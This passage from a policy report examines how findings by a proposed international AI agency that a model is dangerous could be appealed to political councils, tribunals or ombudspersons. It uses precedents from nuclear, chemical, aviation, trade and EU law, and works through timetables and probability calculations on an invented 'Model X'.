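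That was sensible, because the government that had used the weapons was gone and its successor was opening sites and handing over documents. The decision is also a good argument for separating findings from consequences. Governments could forgive Syria because the politics had changed, without revising the conclusions about who dropped the gas.

### Three bodies that overruled or restrained experts

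The World Heritage Committee shows what can happen when governments vote on expert advice in which they have a stake. Its 21 member states decide which places join UNESCO's World Heritage List. Two expert organizations assess the nominations, ICOMOS for monuments and the International Union for Conservation of Nature for natural sites. They can recommend that the committee accept a nomination, ask for more information, send it back for substantial revision or reject it. The committee decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

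In 2011 UNESCO's external auditor warned that the World Heritage Committee was departing from the experts' advice more and more often. Most of these departures favoured the nominating state by listing sites that the experts considered unready. Members have little reason to oppose each other's nominations. A country that opposes a neighbour's cathedral this year may need that neighbour's vote for its own national park next year, and nobody on the committee represents the people who would prefer a shorter and more credible list.

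Governments also resist unwelcome findings about sites already on the list. In June 2021 UNESCO recommended that the committee declare the Great Barrier Reef "in danger". Australia, then a member of the committee, lobbied hard against this, and in July the committee postponed the decision and asked for another report. Australia objected mainly to the procedure and to being singled out for damage caused by global warming, while the reef's condition was not much in dispute. A political body can properly consider such objections, but the "in danger" label combined a scientific judgment with a diplomatic rebuke, so the committee could not withhold the rebuke without seeming to reject the science.

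A numerical limit does not keep politics out of enforcement. The European Union's budget rules set a ceiling of 3% of national income for government deficits, and by 2003 France and Germany had both exceeded it. Nobody seriously contested the figures. The European Commission recommended that finance ministers move both countries a step closer to fines. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. On 25 November the recommendations failed to win the necessary majority, and the ministers put the procedures on hold. The EU's highest court later annulled that decision, but it did not require the ministers to adopt the recommendations. A compute limit for AI would have the same weakness, because someone would still have to vote on what happens when a powerful state exceeds it.

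In 2011 the EU reversed the default. If the Commission recommends fining a euro country under the budget rules, the fine now takes effect unless ministers reject it within ten days by a qualified majority, which is a large majority that takes account of countries' size. This should have made fines almost automatic. But in 2016, after ministers had agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, the Commission itself recommended fines of zero. Once ministers could no longer easily block a penalty, governments had more reason to put pressure on the officials who proposed it. A default that strengthens an AI agency's staff would also give governments more reason to lobby them, so the staff would need better protection.

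Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a committee of ten experts called the enforcement branch ruled on whether countries had met their commitments. A country could appeal a ruling about its emissions target to the meeting of all parties, but only on the ground that it had been denied due process. The meeting could set the ruling aside by a three-quarters majority of those voting, but it then had to return the case to the experts rather than decide it itself.

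Croatia brought the only appeal. In 2009 the enforcement branch found that Croatia had wrongly added 3.5 million tonnes to the past emissions figure used to calculate its allowance, and suspended it from emissions trading. Croatia replied that a decision under the parent climate convention had allowed the addition. It appealed early in 2010, governments failed to reach a decision that year, and Croatia withdrew the appeal in 2011. The experts' ruling stood throughout. The restrictions on appeals protected the ruling from political bargaining, but they suited the case badly because Croatia's main complaint was about the meaning of a legal text, and it had to present this as a denial of due process, the only ground available.

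### The case for a political appeal

States are more likely to join an agency if governments keep some control over it. Joining is voluntary, and few states would let an official they cannot overrule declare them in breach of a security treaty. A vote can also give a finding weight. When 23 governments from several continents support a report, the accused state will find it harder to dismiss as the work of a biased official.

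Governments can also consider interests that inspectors should ignore. Jenkins defends the IAEA Board's discretion for this reason. In November 2003 the Board chose not to find Iran in non-compliance because Iran had just promised European ministers that it would suspend uranium enrichment. The next year, inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had secretly produced small quantities of material usable in weapons. The Board expressed concern but made no formal finding. It accepted that the government had not known, and the experiments had ended. Jenkins thinks later events supported this judgment, although he concedes that a formal finding would have set a more useful precedent.

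An international commission on nuclear disarmament took the opposite view in 2009. It wanted the IAEA to confine itself to technical criteria and leave the politics to the Security Council, because delay over Iran had put the agency's credibility at risk. Jenkins answers that the same governments sit on both bodies and can use discretion in either. He also doubts that officials would be more neutral than governments. In 2005 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, openly opposed a finding against Iran, and Jenkins believes there would have been no such finding if ElBaradei had made the decision.

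This is a good argument against trusting a director-general with every decision, but a weaker one for letting governments decide what happened. The Board could have accepted the facts about South Korea, said that they amounted to a breach, and imposed no penalty. Because it made no finding, later Boards had to guess whether it had seen no breach or had excused one. Jenkins himself acknowledges that the Board does not state its reasons for making or withholding a finding.

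### Allies, blocs and accusers

Governments on the council may vote to protect their allies. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 and voted against doing so in 2026. The facts of the two cases differ, but Russia's and China's relations with the West had also changed greatly, and an outsider cannot tell how much each difference mattered. If members vote in blocs, they may never confirm a finding against a state with many allies, and they may confirm one against an isolated state on weak evidence.

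Accusers have interests too. The United States co-sponsored and voted on the September 2026 resolution while it was at war with Iran. The resolution would have passed without the US vote, by 22 to 3, but Iran would have had less reason to complain. The rule for challenge inspections is better in this respect because it excludes both the accuser and the accused.

Exclusion would be harder in AI because many states could have a stake. A rival of the country where Model X was developed would gain from a restriction, while countries whose companies use the model would lose. If the agency excluded every interested state, it might have few voters left. It could instead exclude only the developer's home state and any state that supplied evidence or requested the investigation, and require the others to explain their votes in writing. Written explanations would make it awkward for a country to accept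 a statistical method in one case and reject it when an ally is involved, although governments can still invent respectable reasons for their votes.

The agency should also publish how often the council departs from the staff's findings and whose interests the departures serve. The council may be correcting mistakes if it overturns one finding in ten, spread across rivals and allies alike, but it is probably protecting its members and their allies if the overturned findings all concern them.

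### What the council should be able to decide

An appeal can challenge the facts of a finding, the procedure behind it or its consequences. Governments are well placed to judge consequences because they have to weigh safety against trade, diplomacy and the benefits of the technology. They can also judge simple procedural questions, such as whether the staff disclosed the draft or ignored a reply. They have no special ability to judge the facts, such as whether a checklist helped nine novices.

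Yet a complete ban on factual appeals would leave some wrong findings in place. If a state discovers that the staff tested the wrong version of a model, for example, the council should be able to act on that. The Kyoto rule let governments return a case without deciding it themselves. An AI council could similarly send a factual question to reviewers who had not worked on the case, set a deadline, and accept their answer. It should be able to do this only once for each finding unless new evidence appears, because otherwise a state could delay a restriction indefinitely by asking one question after another.

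Some disputes involve both fact and policy. The council is the right body to decide how large a gain counts as "substantial", and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. But it should settle both questions before the staff test a model, and apply the same answers to every country. If it could change the threshold after seeing the results, members could overturn a finding without appearing to dispute any evidence. In the invented case, raising the threshold for Model X from 10 points to 20 would reduce the probability of substantial help from about 50% to less than 30%.

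### The council votes on Model X

Suppose the council in the invented case has 35 members and the treaty lets it vote on the finding as a whole. Fifteen members want to keep the finding, nine want to reject it and eleven would abstain.

| Rule | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|
| Members must confirm it by a majority of votes for and against | It stands, by 15 to 9 |
| A majority of all 35 members must confirm it | It falls, because it is three votes short of 18 |
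| A majority of all 35 members may overturn it | It stands, because only nine want to reject it |
| Any member may veto it | It falls |

None of these results tells anyone whether the checklist produced one of the successes or two.

A better treaty would make the council vote on separate questions. The developer's government complains that the director-general trusted the agency's own engineers, who wrote the checklist, over an independent biologist. This is a fair complaint about procedure, and the council upholds it. The council suspends the finding's legal effect until the new trial is complete, and requires that the new trial be run by people who had no part in the first.

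The government also asks the council to raise the threshold to 20 points. The council refuses to change it for a model that the staff have already tested, but agrees to discuss it for future cases.

The council then considers what to do during the two months of the new trial. The experts' estimates of the chance of substantial help range from 38% to 55%. The council votes 19 to 10, with six abstentions, to bar any wider release of Model X for those two months. It explains that a mistaken release would be harder to reverse than a short delay, and states that it has not found the model dangerous.

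The developer had no right to address the council and now faces two months of lost sales under a decision that its own government failed to prevent. It believes the treaty does not allow the council to restrict a model without a valid finding. Nineteen governments have voted that the council can, but they are unlikely to judge their own powers impartially.

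## Appeal to a court, tribunal or ombudsperson

In the hypothetical Model X case, the developer believes that the political council had no power to restrict its model without a valid finding. Courts often settle disputes about officials' powers, but the developer would have trouble finding one that could hear this dispute.

### Why an international organization is hard to sue

Treaties usually give an international organization immunity, so national courts cannot hear a case against it unless it agrees. Without immunity, a court in the developer's home country could strike down the agency's finding, and a court in a rival country could order the agency to hand over its test questions.

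Immunity can also leave people without a remedy. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit.

Some courts have tried to limit immunity. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1999 that judges should consider whether a claimant has a reasonable alternative to suing. But in 2013 it let the Netherlands uphold the UN's immunity against relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica, who had no alternative. In a 2019 case about a loan for a power plant, the US Supreme Court ruled that some organizations have only the immunity of a foreign government, which does not cover commercial activity. That ruling would probably not help an AI developer, because finding that a model is dangerous is an official act, not a commercial one.

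No general international court hears outsiders' complaints about international organizations. A tribunal at the International Labour Organization hears complaints from staff of the IAEA, the OPCW and WHO, but a company cannot ask it to examine a finding. In 2003 the tribunal ruled that the OPCW's member states had unlawfully dismissed the organization's first Director-General, José Bustani, after an American campaign against him.

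The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, accepts only states as parties, so neither the developer nor the agency can be one. Some UN bodies and agencies may ask it for an advisory opinion, but an assessed state would first have to persuade other governments to request one. *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart, 2014) observes that global regulators pursue specialized missions with no higher authority to correct them. Drafters of an AI treaty would therefore have to create a route of appeal.

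### Arbitration at the IAEA

The IAEA's Statute sends disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties agree on another method. Member states can use this procedure against each other, but not to sue the IAEA.

Safeguards agreements go further because the agency is itself a party to them. Most follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which lets either side take a dispute to three arbitrators. The state and the agency each name one, and those two choose the chair. If any of these choices is not made within 30 days, the ICJ's president can make it. A decision requires the agreement of two arbitrators and binds both sides.

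Paragraph 22 excludes the most important disputes. Arbitrators may not consider a Board finding under paragraph 19, the rule on possible diversion described in the previous section, or what the Board does because of that finding. *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) reports that negotiators debated whether arbitrators should hear disputes about diversion, and decided to protect the Board's power to judge non-compliance. The state could not have used arbitration in any of the six cases that the Board had reported to the Security Council by 2023.

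Arbitrators could still interpret the rest of an agreement. Iran and the agency disagree about whether Iran must submit early designs of nuclear plants, for example, and a tribunal could rule on that without deciding whether Iran wanted a bomb. But Fisher and Mayhew found that neither the agency nor any state had ever used arbitration. They expect a request would be highly political and the loser would lose credibility, so both sides prefer to negotiate.

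If an AI treaty copied this clause, a state could go to arbitration over inspectors' access to a data centre but not over a finding that Model X is dangerous.

### Appeals from the aviation council

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a council of 36 states that can decide disputes between members about the aviation treaty. Under Article 84, the losing state can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, and the appeal satisfies this rule because the opponent is the other state. An AI treaty could do the same by making the state that requested an investigation defend the finding.

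In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to aircraft registered in Qatar. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council. The four states replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's conduct outside aviation, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate. The Council rejected these objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and the four states appealed. One of their complaints was that the Council had voted in secret without deliberating or giving reasons.

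ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) describes the Court's task as deciding whether the Council's decision was "correct". The judges examined the legal questions themselves and unanimously rejected the appeal. They also held that the procedure had not been fundamentally unfair. But they noted that the Council consists of government representatives and is not a true judicial body. They added that they could review its future decisions better if those decisions included reasons of law and fact.

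Judges can interpret a treaty themselves even if the body that made the original decision gave no reasons, but they can't interpret a laboratory trial that way. If an AI agency gave no reasons for a finding, a court would have to send the finding back or start the whole inquiry again.

The appeal took two years and settled only whether the Council could hear the case. The four states lifted their restrictions in January 2021 after a political agreement, before the Council had decided whether they were lawful. The journal note *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* counts the case as only the second appeal from the Council that the Court had heard, nearly fifty years after the first, which arose from a dispute between India and Pakistan. In 2025 the Council decided the substance of a dispute for the first time, and held Russia responsible for the destruction of Flight MH17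 over Ukraine. Russia appealed, and the case could show how closely the Court will examine the Council's findings of fact.

### Review of European Commission decisions

The European Union's courts have direct power over its institutions. A company has two months to challenge a Commission decision addressed to it. The General Court can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. A further appeal to the Court of Justice is limited to points of law. Under the AI Act, the judges may also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company cannot normally challenge preliminary findings before the final decision.

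The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models are new. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026. Cases about online platforms give a better idea of how long a challenge takes. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, contested its designation under a competition law through a fast-track procedure and lost after eight months. In 2024, the owner of the adult site Stripchat challenged its designation as a very large platform, and the General Court ruled in October 2026. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard among the issues in that case.

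The two-month restriction on Model X would expire long before either kind of case ended. A company can ask the judges to suspend a decision in the meantime, but it must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales rarely qualify because money can make up for them. ByteDance asked for a suspension but failed to prove urgency.

### The Kadi cases

In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody told him the grounds or the evidence. He could not sue the Security Council, so he went to the EU courts to challenge the EU regulation that carried out its decision.

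In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it applied to him. The EU had not told him the grounds or given him a hearing, which also kept the judges from reviewing the case. But the Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct these faults.

The Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, invited Kadi to comment and kept him on the EU list. It did not have the underlying evidence. Kadi sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him a second time. It required the authorities to:

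1. disclose at least the summary of reasons, and let the person answer it;
2. examine the answer carefully, and ask the UN committee for more information if necessary; and
3. show the judges enough evidence to support at least one of the reasons.

If the authorities cannot show the person evidence for security reasons, they can show it to the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is justified and how much weight the evidence deserves. If the authorities will not show it even to the judges, the judges must decide without it. In Kadi's case, most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for them.

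A developer might follow Kadi's example and sue the government that enforces an AI agency's order. But courts in different countries may disagree, which is a serious drawback for an international agreement. One court could lift the restriction on Model X while another upheld it, and people could then obtain the model from the first country. An appeal within the agency would give every member the same answer, and national judges might then decline to intervene.

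### The sanctions Ombudsperson

In December 2009, the year after Kadi's first victory, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson for its Al-Qaida sanctions list. A listed person or company can apply directly, without help from a government. The Ombudsperson collects information from states for several months, discusses it with the applicant and reports to the sanctions committee.

At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and any of the committee's 15 members could block a removal. In 2011 the Security Council changed the rules so that if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all its members agree to keep them. A member who disagrees with the removal can have the question sent to the Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto. The sanctions continue until the Council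 decides. According to a United Nations page from 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

Malanjum (2024) reports in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests (about 70%) and denying 31. Kadi was among the people removed from the list, in October 2012, while his second case was still before the Court of Justice.

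The figures don't show that 70% of all listings were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also asks whether there are sufficient grounds for a listing now, without reviewing the original decision, so someone who left a terrorist group years ago might succeed even if the committee was right to list him.

By September 2024, the Ombudsperson had 22 arrangements for seeing classified information, but the office still depends on governments to provide it. In the two cases completed in the previous six months, seven states had not responded. Since June 2024, applicants have received a redacted copy of the full report instead of only a summary. Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, also warned that the office lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat. In August 2024, the committee approved one man's removal 14 months after his case began.

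The Court of Justice held in 2013 that even the improved procedure did not provide effective judicial protection. An ombudsperson could still be useful to an AI agency, because states might show one trusted official intelligence that they would not show a court. The official could also hear a developer whose own government would not support it. But the agency's ombudsperson would have to work several times faster than the UN's to be useful against a two-month restriction.

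### How judges examine scientific decisions

The standard of review determines how closely an appeal body examines a decision. Judges may do as little as check that officials followed the procedure, or as much as decide the whole matter again. Courts that deal with science often choose something in between and ask whether a competent official could reasonably have reached the decision on the evidence.

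The ICJ took this approach in its 2014 *Whaling in the Antarctic* judgment. Commercial whaling was banned, but a treaty let governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia argued that Japan was using this exception as a cover for commercial whaling. The Court asked whether the programme's design and execution were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, without trying to settle what good science is.

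Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. In the first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales altogether and no humpbacks, and the minke catch fell to 103 in one season. Yet Japan kept the same objectives and sample sizes. The Court also found that Japan had not properly explained how it chose those sizes or considered whether it could kill fewer whales. By 12 votes to 4, it ruled that the permits did not qualify as scientific.

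The judges needed little knowledge of biology to see that the programme's practice did not match its plan. Even so, some dissenting judges thought the majority had gone too far into the programme's scientific merits. Testing an explanation is hard to separate from judging the science, especially when the explanation is about a sample size.

The WTO's appeal body set out a more detailed test in *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), part of a long dispute about the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A government may restrict imports to protect health if it bases the restriction on a risk assessment. Judges reviewing that assessment should not ask whether it is correct. They should:

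1. identify the scientific basis for the restriction, which may be a minority view;
2. check that this view comes from a respected and qualified source and meets the standards of the scientific community;
3. check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports the conclusions; and
4. decide whether the risk assessment is enough to justify the restriction.

The lower panel in the hormones case had gone beyond this by using its own experts to decide which science was best. Two of those experts had worked on earlier international evaluations of the hormones, which the EU disputed. The appeal body held that consulting them was unfair to the EU. It reversed the panel's conclusions on the ban but lacked the facts to reach its own, so the scientific question was still unresolved after years of litigation.

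An older EU case shows how judges without technical expertise can review a decision based on expert advice. In 1991 the Court of Justice considered whether a university in Munich could import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission had refused, on the advice of an expert group, because it thought a European microscope was just as good. The Court declared the decision invalid without comparing the microscopes itself, because the group's members had not been shown to know the relevant sciences, the university had not been given a hearing, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate.

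### Model X before a tribunal

Suppose the treaty in the invented case lets states and developers appeal to a tribunal of three judges, advised by an independent scientist. The developer argues first that the council could not restrict Model X after suspending the finding's legal effect. This is a question of law, so the judges should answer it themselves, as the ICJ did in the Qatar case. If the treaty allows only restrictions based on a finding in force, the council has exceeded its powers. The judges could still keep the restriction in place for a few weeks, as in the first Kadi case, to give governments time to find a lawful way to continue it.

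The judges should review the finding itself with a test like the WTO's. The director-general may prefer the engineers' view of their own checklist to the independent biologist's, but must give a reason beyond who holds each view. The published statement gives no such reason, so the finding fails the third step.

The judges might also notice how little the result, 50.3%, exceeds the 50% standard of proof. It comes from multiplying a 71.8% chance that the true gain is above 10 points by the agency biologists' estimate of 70%. If they had said 69%, the result would have been

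0.718 × 0.69 ≈ 0.495,

and the finding would have failed. Their individual estimates ranged from 50% to 85%, so nobody can sensibly claim to know the average to within one point. The judges do not need a better estimate of their own to see this.

| Possible error | Would the tribunal catch it? |
|---|---|
| The staff moved the threshold after seeing the results | Yes, if a dated document records the original threshold |
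| The staff ignored the developer's point about the checklist | Yes, by comparing the reply with the final reasons |
| The biologists were not qualified to judge the stand-in task | Yes, from their records |
| The staff claimed more certainty than the evidence allows | Probably, if the finding shows the calculation |
| Success at the stand-in task does not predict success at dangerous tasks | Probably not, if qualified biologists believe that it does and explain why |
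| The engineers failed to elicit the model's full abilities | Only if their effort was plainly inadequate |
| Someone recorded a novice's result wrongly and nobody noticed | No, because the judges do not repeat the trial |

The tribunal would do better to annul the finding, explain the fault and return the case to staff who had not worked on it than to decide the whole matter again. A full rehearing would catch more of these errors, but the tribunal would need its own laboratory and months of extra time, and its scientists could make the same mistakes as the agency's. An annulment would not mean that Model X is safe, and the judges should say so openly because the developer will have strong reason to advertise its victory as a clearance.

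States can also disable a tribunal by blocking appointments to it. The WTO's appeal body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members for more than two years. An AI treaty could let judges stay in office until their successors take over, or have an outside official fill vacancies, as the president of the International Court of Justice can in arbitration over nuclear safeguards.

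Assessed parties have no reason to appeal against a mistaken clearance, so the treaty should let any member state challenge one. The same test would apply, and the state would also have to identify a specific fault. A rival government could use this right to delay a competitor's product, so an appeal should not by itself keep the model off the market. The challenger would have to persuade the judges that a temporary restriction was justified, and the judges would have to weigh lost sales against possible irreversible harm.

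## A complete procedure for one finding, with its time limits and errors

If an agency ran all these checks one after another, a harmless model could stay off the market for months. The illustrative timetable below fits most of them into 30 days for the invented Model X case. No treaty or agency uses this timetable.

| Day | Main step | What else can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The staff issue a provisional finding and pause any wider release of Model X | They secure the weights and logs, and draw the reviewers by lot |
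| 2 | The agency publishes a short statement of reasons and sends the draft finding to the state and the developer | The developer's outside experts start reading the file, and the reviewers start rescoring the trial |
| 12 | The state and the developer reply | The agency starts recruiting for a new trial if the reply raises a serious doubt |
| 20 | The reviewers report | The expert committee meets and votes by day 23 |
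| 25 | The director-general issues a final finding or admits that the case is unproved | The council considers any request to renew the pause |
| 30 | The pause lapses unless the final finding supports it | The state and the developer prepare their appeals |
| After 30 | The council and the tribunal hear appeals | Any restriction stays in force unless one of them lifts it |

### The order of the steps

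The staff order the pause before giving their reasons because a developer that knew what they suspected could release the model more widely before the pause. The reasons can follow two days later. The staff must already know their grounds when they order the pause, and they need the two days mainly to remove dangerous details and trade secrets from the reasons.

The reviewers should read the reply before they finish. In the Model X case the developer's experts found the problem with the checklist, and reviewers who had reported earlier might have missed it. But the reviewers can start rescoring the recordings and recalculating the results on day 2, before either side's arguments influence them. This gives them 18 days, ten of which overlap with the time for the reply. If they waited for the reply before starting, the final finding would come on day 35, after the pause had lapsed.

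A new trial takes about two months, so it cannot fit into this timetable. If the agency starts one on day 12, when it first hears about the checklist, it will have the results around day 72. Waiting for the final finding would delay them until day 85. Starting early might waste some money on recruitment if the reviewers later decide that no trial is necessary.

On day 25 the director-general would still have only the 50.3% probability and the 7–5 vote against the finding, and should ask the council to renew the pause until the trial ends.

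Appeals against the finding have to wait until it is final, but the developer should be able to challenge the pause from day 2. That challenge should be limited to grounds that a single judge can settle within days, such as a claim that the staff tested the wrong version.

### Deadlines in other systems

| Step | Model X timetable | Scher and colleagues' draft | EU regulation | Chemical Weapons Convention |
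|---|---|---|---|---|
| First written grounds | 2 days after the pause | No duty to give any | No deadline | 72 hours after inspectors return from a challenge inspection |
| Reply | 10 days | 5 days, for a state questioned by another state | At least 21 days | 10 days, for a state questioned by another state |
| Final decision | Day 25 | No deadline | No deadline, but a time limit on fines | 30 days after a challenge inspection |
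| End of a temporary restriction | Day 30, unless renewed | When the secretariat thinks it safe | No fixed date | Not applicable |

The ten-day limit for answering another state comes from *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Scher and colleagues halved it to five days because digital developments spread so quickly, and they warn that even five days may be too long. Five days may be enough for a government to answer a question, but it would leave little time to check a trial. If each of the 120 recordings takes an hour to review, three experts dividing them equally would each need a full working week before they could write anything.

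The EU's 21-day period would use up most of a 30-day pause. It suits fines because they can wait. The European Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Its investigative steps can extend this limit to ten years, and a court case can extend it further.

The chemical weapons deadlines show that an international body can plan to finish a technical investigation in about a month. A state may delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country, according to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The inspection can then last 84 hours, and the final report is due 30 days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the rules. This adds up to about 38 days. Scher and colleagues allow only 24 hours before access, which makes sense because a developer can delete a file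 much faster than a factory can remove its equipment.

Requiring a statement of reasons on day 2 is reasonable. Inspectors investigating an alleged chemical attack work in harder conditions, and they must send a situation report within 24 hours of arriving, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

Leading AI companies now release new versions every few months, which is faster than any of these rules allow for. In 2026 the American testing centre CAISI assessed three new Chinese models, each from a different developer, within about three months. If a developer replaces its model every 90 days, a final finding on day 25 is still useful, but a new trial's result on day 72 comes shortly before the next version. ByteDance's fast-track court case lasted eight months, long enough for two replacements at that rate.

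A finding should therefore carry over to the next version of a model until the developer shows that it has removed the dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer could avoid the finding on day 24 by changing the version number. The agency would have to retest promptly, so that a restriction does not stay in place long after the developer has fixed the problem. The agency also needs a way to reopen a case after clearing a model. The EU regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly, or if the Commission relied on false or incomplete information.

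### What a second opinion adds

The review takes most of the 25 days, so it needs to improve the finding considerably. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in ten of the models an agency tests is dangerous. The staff's test detects 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones.

Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the staff flag 90 of them. They also flag 135 of the 900 harmless models. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

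90 / (90 + 135) = 40%.

The test is fairly good, but most of the models it flags are harmless because harmless models are so much more common.

Now a second team examines the 225 flagged models. It has the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the staff's. It confirms 90% of the 90 dangerous models, or 81, and 15% of the 135 harmless ones, or about 20. The probability rises to

81 / (81 + 20.25) = 80%.

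Suppose instead that the second team simply repeats the staff's result half the time, perhaps because it reads their report first, and judges independently the other half. It then confirms 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 95% of the dangerous models and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 57.5% of the harmless ones. The probability is only

(90 × 0.95) / (90 × 0.95 + 135 × 0.575) ≈ 52%.

| Who must flag a model before the agency restricts it | Dangerous models restricted, out of 100 | Harmless models restricted, out of 900 | Chance that a restricted model is dangerous |
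|---|---|---|---|
| The staff alone | 90 | 135 | 40% |
| The staff and an independent team | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| The staff and a team that copies half the time | 86 | 78 | 52% |

A team that sometimes copies disagrees only when it has judged for itself, so its disagreement is as informative as an independent team's. In both cases, disagreement lowers the probability from 40% to about 7%. An agency that doubts its reviewers' independence should give little weight to their agreement but take their disagreement seriously.

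Independent review frees about 115 harmless models from restriction, but it also lets through nine additional dangerous ones. It is worth having only if a missed danger is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm (115 / 9 ≈ 13). At the ten-to-one ratio used earlier, the review is just worth having. At twenty to one, the agency should keep a model restricted even after the reviewers have cleared it.

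The base rate matters for Model X too. The staff calculated their original 58% with no prior opinion about how much the model would help. If experience had shown that only one model in ten gives substantial help, their figure should have been lower.

### Interim measures

An interim measure restricts a model before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. Article 5(3) of the EU regulation lets the Commission impose one on a general-purpose AI model only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission also needs a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests one on first examination.

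A pause's shorter length does not by itself justify this lower standard of proof, although that is the usual argument for it. A pause does less harm than a lasting ban if the model is harmless, but it also prevents less harm if the model is dangerous. Suppose that banning a harmless model for 24 months is as bad as leaving a dangerous one on sale for 24 months. The threshold F / (F + M) from the first section is then 50%. For a one-month pause, F and M are each one twenty-fourth as large, so the threshold is still 50%.

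The result changes if the harm is irreversible. If the developer is about to publish the weights, a delay of one month in stopping it would allow all the damage. The cost of a false alarm is still only a twenty-fourth, so the threshold falls to

(1/24) / (1/24 + 1) = 4%.

A treaty could therefore set different standards for different pauses. It might require a probability of 25% to pause a model that people use through the developer's servers, and 5% to stop the developer from publishing a model's weights. Model X meets both standards, because even the lowest expert estimate is 38%.

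The EU regulation doesn't say when an interim measure expires, how often the Commission may renew it, or whether a developer receives compensation for a mistake. EU competition law at least requires the Commission to fix a period, but that period can last years. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of an investigation that has no deadline, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

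The order was also slow, coming six months after the investigation began in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission spent part of that time hearing Meta's side and responding to its offer to admit rivals for a fee. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the decision rejected Meta's argument that this offer restored meaningful access. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* notes that the order was only the second of its kind under the EU's current competition rules, after one against Broadcom in 2019.

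Hearing the company first was reasonable in a dispute about market access. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* quotes the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, warning that competition "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted", but she could still wait six months. An agency that suspected a model was helping people make biological weapons could not wait that long, so it would have to act first and hear the developer within days.

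Acting first makes a firm expiry date more important. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, urgent changes to compute limits lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The same rule could apply to pauses.

In the Model X timetable, the council may renew the pause once, for up to 60 days, if the agency identifies the missing evidence and says when it will have it. Here the missing evidence is the result of the new trial, which should end before the renewed pause expires on day 90. If the result is still unclear, the pause ends. The council could then impose a lasting restriction only by saying openly that it accepts a lower standard of proof. Any delay the developer causes, for example by withholding logs, should extend the pause by the same number of days.

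Compensation is harder to design. If the agency pauses models that have a 25% chance of being dangerous, three out of four paused models will be harmless, even if nobody makes a mistake. The agency might stop ordering pauses if it had to compensate the developer of every harmless model it paused. But if it paid only when its staff had been careless, most of these developers would bear the whole cost of a precaution that benefits everyone else.

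European experience suggests that compensation is rarely paid when it is limited to cases of official fault. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying a rival, TNT. The EU courts annulled that decision because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of its economic model. UPS then sought about €1.7 billion in damages, but in 2022 the General Court rejected the claim because UPS had not proved that this failure caused its losses.

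A compensation fund financed by all developers would avoid arguments about fault. With the invented error rates above, the staff would wrongly pause 135 of every 1,000 models. If each pause cost €20 million and the fund repaid half of that, it would need €1.35 billion, or €1.35 million for each model tested. A large developer could afford that, but a university could not, so each developer's fee should depend on its revenue. The fund should pay nothing to a developer that concealed evidence.

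### How the checks interfere with one another

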